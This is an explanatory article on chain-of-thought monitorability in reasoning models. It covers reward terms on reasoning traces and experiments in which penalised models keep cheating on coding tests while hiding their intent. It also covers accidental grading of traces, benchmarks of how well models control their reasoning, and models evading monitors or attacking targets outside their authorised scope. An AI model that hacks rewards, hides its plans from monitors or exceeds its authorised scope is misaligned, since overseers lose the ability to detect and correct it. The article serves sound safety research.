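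A model can avoid this by correcting the mistake in its written reasoning. In one example, a trace began with the false claim that a boat was far from some potted plants. The model, Vision-R1, repeated the claim, noticed that it contradicted another description, decided the opening might be a mistake, and correctly answered that the boat and plants were next to each other. The model rejected the false statement, and its answer still followed from the trace as a whole. This is another reason to let the model continue writing after the edit when computing a sensitivity reward.

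Basu and Chakraborty report a "faithfulness paradox", in which models that depend more on their reasoning steps are also more likely to agree with a wrong answer. The correlation across 11 models was 0.53 and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They showed each model its own reasoning, claimed that it led to a wrong answer, and asked whether the model agreed. If the reasoning was sound, a model that followed it would have disagreed. The result is therefore weak evidence that relying on its reasoning makes a model easier to mislead.

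### Whether faithful reasoning could improve accuracy

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that faithfulness could make training more effective. All the methods above are designed as if a developer must give something up for faithfulness or protect it. The proposal was theoretical when posted, and experiments were planned.

The outcome still decides whether a trace earns a reward. One or more reviewer models then identify the steps in the trace that helped solve the problem and direct the reward to them, or rewrite the trace without its useless parts for the model to train on. The reviewers see only the text, so they can reinforce the steps that worked only if the text reflects how the model solved the problem. Otherwise, they reinforce the wrong steps and the model learns less. The hope is that faithful reasoning will become more common because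 it leads to better learning, even though faithfulness itself isn't rewarded.

In the simplest version of the proposal, every token in a useful step gets a reward and all other tokens get none. If each useful token gets a fixed amount, a trace earns more when the reviewers consider more of it useful, so the model could gain by fooling them. According to the proposal, the model gains nothing this way, because the reviewers decide only how to divide the reward, not how large it is. Dividing a fixed total among the useful tokens would keep the reviewers from changing its size, but a persuasive, unfaithful step could still take reward from the step that mattered.

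Faithful reasoning might not spread, even if the model learns more from it. A faithful trace and an unfaithful one that both reach 150 earn the same total reward at first. Reinforcement learning favours faithful traces only if what the model learns from them later makes them succeed more often than unfaithful ones. If the model only gets better at multiplication, both kinds of trace benefit and neither gains an advantage.

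In the closest experiment so far, Gui and colleagues' step-level credit lowered accuracy when used without their other reward. Their verifier checked steps against documents but did not identify which steps had helped, so the result is only indirect evidence against the proposal.

The proposal predicts higher accuracy, shorter traces and more agreement among reviewers. The last two could also appear if the model learned to write in a style that reviewers like. A better experiment would compare, over several training runs, credit assigned by the reviewers with the same amount assigned to random steps. Accuracy should improve more with the reviewers' credit than with random credit. The researchers should also change numbers in the traces before and after training, to test whether training makes the answers depend more on what the model writes.

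They could then repeat the comparison with a model trained to write irrelevant or misleading reasoning. If the reviewers' credit helped that model just as much, the gain would not depend on faithfulness. Letting the model review its own traces would also be useful. According to the proposal, if self-review works equally well, developers could get the same accuracy gain without making the reasoning clearer to others.

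## How training pressure can hide reasoning instead of improving it

A reward that depends on what a model writes can change its writing without changing its behaviour. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to read a coding model's chain of thought and penalises the model whenever the reasoning describes a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by obfuscating, which means continuing to cheat without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

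### How a penalty comes to favour silent cheating

In a made-up example, honest attempts at a hard coding task pass the tests 20% of the time, and cheating always passes them. The model gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 1 if its reasoning trace describes cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward from the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
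| Cheats and says so | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than open cheating, as the developer intended, but silent cheating gets five times the reward of honest work. A monitor that also read the code could catch some silent cheating, but it would have to catch more than 80% of cases for honest work to get the highest reward.

Such a penalty may still seem to work at first, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces, and a model that has always described its cheating will rarely cheat silently. If a group contains three open cheats and one honest success, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the honest success gets an advantage of +1.73. A silent cheat in its place would get the same advantage, so once a few silent cheats occur by chance, training makes them more common.

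OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is the best-known demonstration that training pressure can hide reasoning. OpenAI's models often stated their intentions plainly when they subverted a coding task, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A second language model could catch them by reading the traces, which was valuable because no one can realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports anecdotally that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. When OpenAI penalised these thoughts in training, performance could improve in the short run, but most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

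Developers can use a monitor's findings without rewarding or penalising the trace. In passages from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it uses signals from its monitors to harden its training environments but avoids training directly against the monitors. In the example above, hardening would mean repairing the tests so that the cheat no longer passes and honest work earns the most reward, whatever the model writes in its trace.

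Some indirect pressure remains even then. If developers fix only the tasks where a trace revealed cheating, training continues to reward cheating on the tasks where the model didn't mention it. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on each trace. Mowshowitz thinks precautions like Google's have kept direct pressure too low to do much damage so far, and he lists indirect pressure as one possible reason monitoring is getting harder anyway.

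Another approach is to teach a model to disclose what influences it before reinforcement learning rewards it for cheating. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge cues such as a professor's opinion. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on new kinds of cue, which pointed to wrong answers that earned a high reward. The figures below are percentages.

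| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Responses with an undetected hack | Disclosure of the cue after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training to disclose | 6 | 94 |
| None | 88 | 10 |
| Training to ignore cues | 99 | 1 |

If the disclosure rate covers only responses that exploited a cue, all three models exploited the cues nearly every time. For the model without preparation, about 98% of responses exploited a cue and 90% of those did not disclose it, which gives the 88% reported. If so, training to disclose didn't stop the cheating but made nearly all of it visible. Disclosure had risen from 8% to 42% before reinforcement learning began and kept rising during it, although the environments rewarded only the answer. The traces that disclosed a cue were probably also the most likely to follow it, so the outcome reward reinforced both behaviors.

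### When rewards for the output and the reasoning conflict

Some experiments with rewards on the reasoning have produced obfuscation and others haven't. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a framework for predicting the result before training begins. It splits the reward into two parts:

R = R_output(o) + R_trace(z)

where o is the final output and z is the trace. The model can earn R_output only by doing computation that leads to a good output, while R_trace depends only on the words in the trace. What matters is whether a trace can earn a high R_trace and also describe the computation that earns a high R_output.

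If no such trace exists, the two rewards conflict. They conflict for the coding model above because cheating gets the highest reward from the tests and every accurate description of cheating incurs the penalty. If such a trace exists, the framework calls the rewards orthogonal, as with a reward for writing in capital letters, since the model can still state in capitals that it is about to cheat. The rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do computation that also improves its output, as a reward for sound steps in a proof might.

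The researchers classified pairs of rewards in this way and trained models on them in two settings. In one, the model could put a backdoor into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to track the state of a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin-flip task, a conflicting length penalty made the model abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about.

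Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. The researchers attribute this to the models' strong initial tendency to write their reasoning openly, which takes a lot of pressure to overcome. That could explain why conflicting rewards produced no obfuscation in some experiments. In the coding and mathematics tasks described earlier, for instance, rewarding a model when a monitor detected no cheating made the model's traces more complete.

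The classifications below apply the framework to the auxiliary terms that researchers have proposed. They are inferred from how each term works, and only the classification of the length penalty has been tested directly.

| Term | An honest trace can earn it when | It conflicts with the outcome reward when |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency (DeepSeek-R1) | the model can explain its steps in one language | a step is much easier to express in another |
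| Length penalty | the trace contains padding | the necessary steps don't fit |
| Path efficiency (StaRPO) | the problem has a direct solution | the model has to try a method and abandon it |
| Support from documents (both FaithRL methods, CRAFT) | the answer comes from the documents | the model gets the answer from memory |
| Penalty for cheating that a monitor finds | honest work pays best | cheating pays best |
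| Reward for a monitor's correct prediction | the monitor understands the trace | the monitor misreads an accurate trace |

Most of these terms can be orthogonal on some questions and harmful on others. A limit of 20 tokens would leave room for the complete trace about the pens, but a limit of 10 would leave room only for the sparse one. A training run contains many thousands of questions, so a term could be orthogonal on nearly all of them and still teach the model to hide something on the rest.

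The last two rows look similar but give the model different incentives. Penalizing the model for cheating that a monitor finds gives it a reason not to admit to cheating. Rewarding it for the monitor's accuracy gives it no reason to stay silent, because it receives the same reward for admitting that it cheated as for accurately describing honest work.

Some other terms don't fit the framework neatly because they score the relation between the trace and the answer. CIR and CSR, for example, reward an answer that changes when someone cuts or edits the trace. The framework also assumes that the trace was initially transparent and that the model needed it for the task, so it is of little use for understanding a model that does all the relevant computation without writing it out.

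### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning unintentionally. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that graded responses in its reinforcement learning runs could see the chains of thought. It discovered this after building a system to detect such access automatically and scanning its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes and assesses OpenAI's evidence. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, read an early draft of OpenAI's report, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

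For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). A similar, earlier mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm to monitorability. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to that pressure than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined in the traces did not change substantially.

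Redwood Research mostly agreed. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern about deploying the models that news of the accident would otherwise have added. The tests could still have missed an effect that was too small or too narrow for them to detect.

One reason is noise in the graders. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If slightly different prompts change 3% of the judgements, a change of 1% caused by reading the reasoning would go unnoticed. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens. The reasoning could then have influenced the reward on as many as

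10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

which would still be more reinforcement learning than most experiments on obfuscation have used.

The monitorability score could also miss the most important change. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward only in those. These trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of the total, or 15 in a million (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning this goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its score, stayed the same. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind.

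Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because the model would have to reason about the action. But developers would lose early evidence about its aims. The problem might also spread to later models, because they train partly on the outputs of earlier ones.

Redwood's estimate assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its share of the variation in reward. If the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of that variation, training has the same effect as a run one ten-thousandth as long in which the reasoning alone determines the reward. This is reasonable for simple algorithms, but it fails for GRPO when the other parts of the reward tie, because even a tiny difference between traces then has the same effect as a large one. Exact ties are less common with a grader that scores on a ten-point scale than with a checker that gives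 0 or 1, so this may not have mattered much here.

### How well models control their own reasoning

Training can remove a topic from a model's reasoning traces even if the model could not have left it out when asked. Controllability concerns a different risk, which is that a model might change its reasoning to suit a reader if it has information that someone is reading it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a benchmark for how well models can control their reasoning. Each of its over 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply, which ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models among the 13 tested.

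*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the researchers' own summary, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its final output 61.9% of the time and instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time, so the models weren't simply bad at following instructions. The models also understood what the researchers wanted. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

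Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by up to four percentage points. Prompts optimised for control worked on the instructions used to develop them but transferred poorly to others. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was an outlier at 36.1%, possibly because Anthropic put more direct pressure on its reasoning than on that of later models, but no one has confirmed this.

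OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, since a model that can't keep a specific word out of its reasoning probably can't hide a plan from it either. It also called the benchmark an early warning and promised to report the score for future frontier models. Within months the score had risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The last column of the table below converts them into the chance that any one sentence breaks the instruction, assuming that a trace has 50 sentences and that slips are independent.

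| Model | Traces that complied | Implied chance of a slip per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% |

A trace fails if it breaks the instruction even once, so modest improvements in each sentence can raise the score a lot. Slips have to become only about eight times rarer for the score to rise from 1.7% to 60.9%. Earlier models may therefore have been closer to controlling their reasoning than their scores made them appear.

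When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning, only calls to software tools. Monitorability fell further when the researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring.

More reassuringly, Financial Express also reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitor that raised those warnings relied partly on the reasoning, some of the drop could come from the reasoning becoming less revealing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs. It often acknowledged the scope in its reasoning before going beyond it, so a reader could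 still learn something important from the trace on those tasks.

Google's Argon shows a similar mixture. By Mowshowitz's summary of Google's results, its reasoning is readable by default, and it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. The architectural argument of Korbak and colleagues would predict this drop, because a model that needs its text as scratch memory has less freedom to write something else there. This limit on evasion may not last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

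### Why reinforcement learning lowered control in one study and raised it in another

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes of this decline in pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. For each, it examined two indirect indicators of monitorability: controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought.

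Models with better pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. OpenAI measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Since developers pretrain larger models mainly to predict text better, progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor even when no one trains on the reasoning.

Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a technique which improved Astra's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a token passes through some of the same layers several times. This lets a model do more steps in sequence before it has to write anything, the reverse of the early exits that Karthik and colleagues proposed. When OpenAI released Astra, it attributed the fall in monitorability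 to greater capability, not recurrent depth. The November finding makes it plausible that architecture contributes in general, but it doesn't show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra.

OpenAI's November study also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, though this doesn't mean they always do. The finding seems to contradict the March results, in which the controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold over a run of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Several differences between the two studies could explain the opposite results, but these explanations are all inferences.

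The most important difference between the OLMo run and frontier training is probably the reward. The OLMo run trained a model on mathematics, where following an instruction about style isn't rewarded, so the model's ability to follow one could fade. Frontier models also train on tasks that reward following instructions. Those instructions concern the output, but Redwood Research notes that training on outputs can spill over into the reasoning. A model that learns to follow instructions more exactly in its answers might also do so in its reasoning traces. If so, the instruction-following training that made reasoning easier to monitor in Xiong and colleagues' experiments could also give a model more control over what it writes in those traces.

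OLMo's score may have fallen partly because its traces got longer. Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, and a longer trace gives the model more chances to break an instruction. If the model has a 2% chance of slipping in each sentence, it will complete a 50-sentence trace without a slip 36% of the time and a 200-sentence trace 2% of the time, even though it controls each sentence equally well. The figures for Astra and its predecessors avoid this problem because they come from traces of similar length.

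Finally, frontier models train on a lot of text written by earlier models. A model that imitates finished reasoning traces may learn to write its own reasoning as just another kind of prose, and may omit whatever the earlier models had learned to leave out. This influence is small when reinforcement learning is run on a single small model.

OpenAI concluded that monitorability will decline as models become more intelligent, but called both of its indicators imperfect. Inc. Russia reported that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Writing only in lowercase letters and concealing a plan are different skills, so a higher controllability score is a reason to test monitors directly but can't replace those tests.

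### Whether to train on the reasoning at all

Many researchers have concluded that developers should not grade the chain of thought during training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues more generally that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour. Training on that method teaches the model to defeat it, so it fails where developers most need it. In 2025, OpenAI similarly recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. Without this pressure, raw traces may contain things that a company doesn't want users to see, but a separate model can summarise or clean them for display. Google has also urged the rest of the industry to preserve transparent reasoning.

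Applied strictly, the rule would exclude nearly every auxiliary term that scores the text of a trace, including rewards from a second reader and even DeepSeek-R1's mild reward for using a single language. Under the conflict framework, this seems broader than necessary, because many of those terms create no incentive to hide anything. But the rule is easier to check, because a program can detect whether a grader received the reasoning, as OpenAI's new system does. To check whether two rewards conflict, a developer must judge what the model would have to write on each kind of task, and could easily get this wrong for a few tasks among thousands.

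The main argument against relying on the rule is that it can't restore monitorability lost for other reasons, such as better pretraining that lets a model do more without writing, or uninformative reasoning inherited from earlier models. Redwood Research thinks that fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models and spillover from rewards on the output may well both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading it reviewed. It therefore considers it a mistake for campaigners or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on the reasoning.

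Anwar and colleagues therefore propose training for informative reasoning with the mutual-information objective that partly repaired their damaged models. This objective involves no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also meets the conflict framework's criterion, because a trace that openly describes cheating can receive as much reward as one that describes honest work.

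Mowshowitz's objection still partly applies. A developer who trains a model to make its traces predict its outputs can no longer treat a high score on that measure as independent evidence of transparency. That evidence has to come from monitors and tests not used in training. On such a test, the coding model that had learned to hide its cheating still hid most of the cheating that remained after retraining. Frontier models might also satisfy the reward in ways that the models tested so far did not.

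The disclosure training that Turpin and colleagues tested lies between these positions. It trains the reasoning, but it ends before the model is rewarded for cheating, and nothing afterwards penalises an admission. A developer could use it and still keep graders away from the reasoning throughout reinforcement learning. The reported results concern planted cues that are easy to name in a sentence, so they don't show that a model would be as open about a complicated plan.

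These policies all depend on a company knowing what its graders read, and OpenAI and Anthropic each found out what theirs were reading only after training several models. When OpenAI announced the controllability benchmark in March, it repeated its commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model to come with a controllability score, turned out to be one of the affected models. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems, which mainly try to do well on whatever their own training might have checked.
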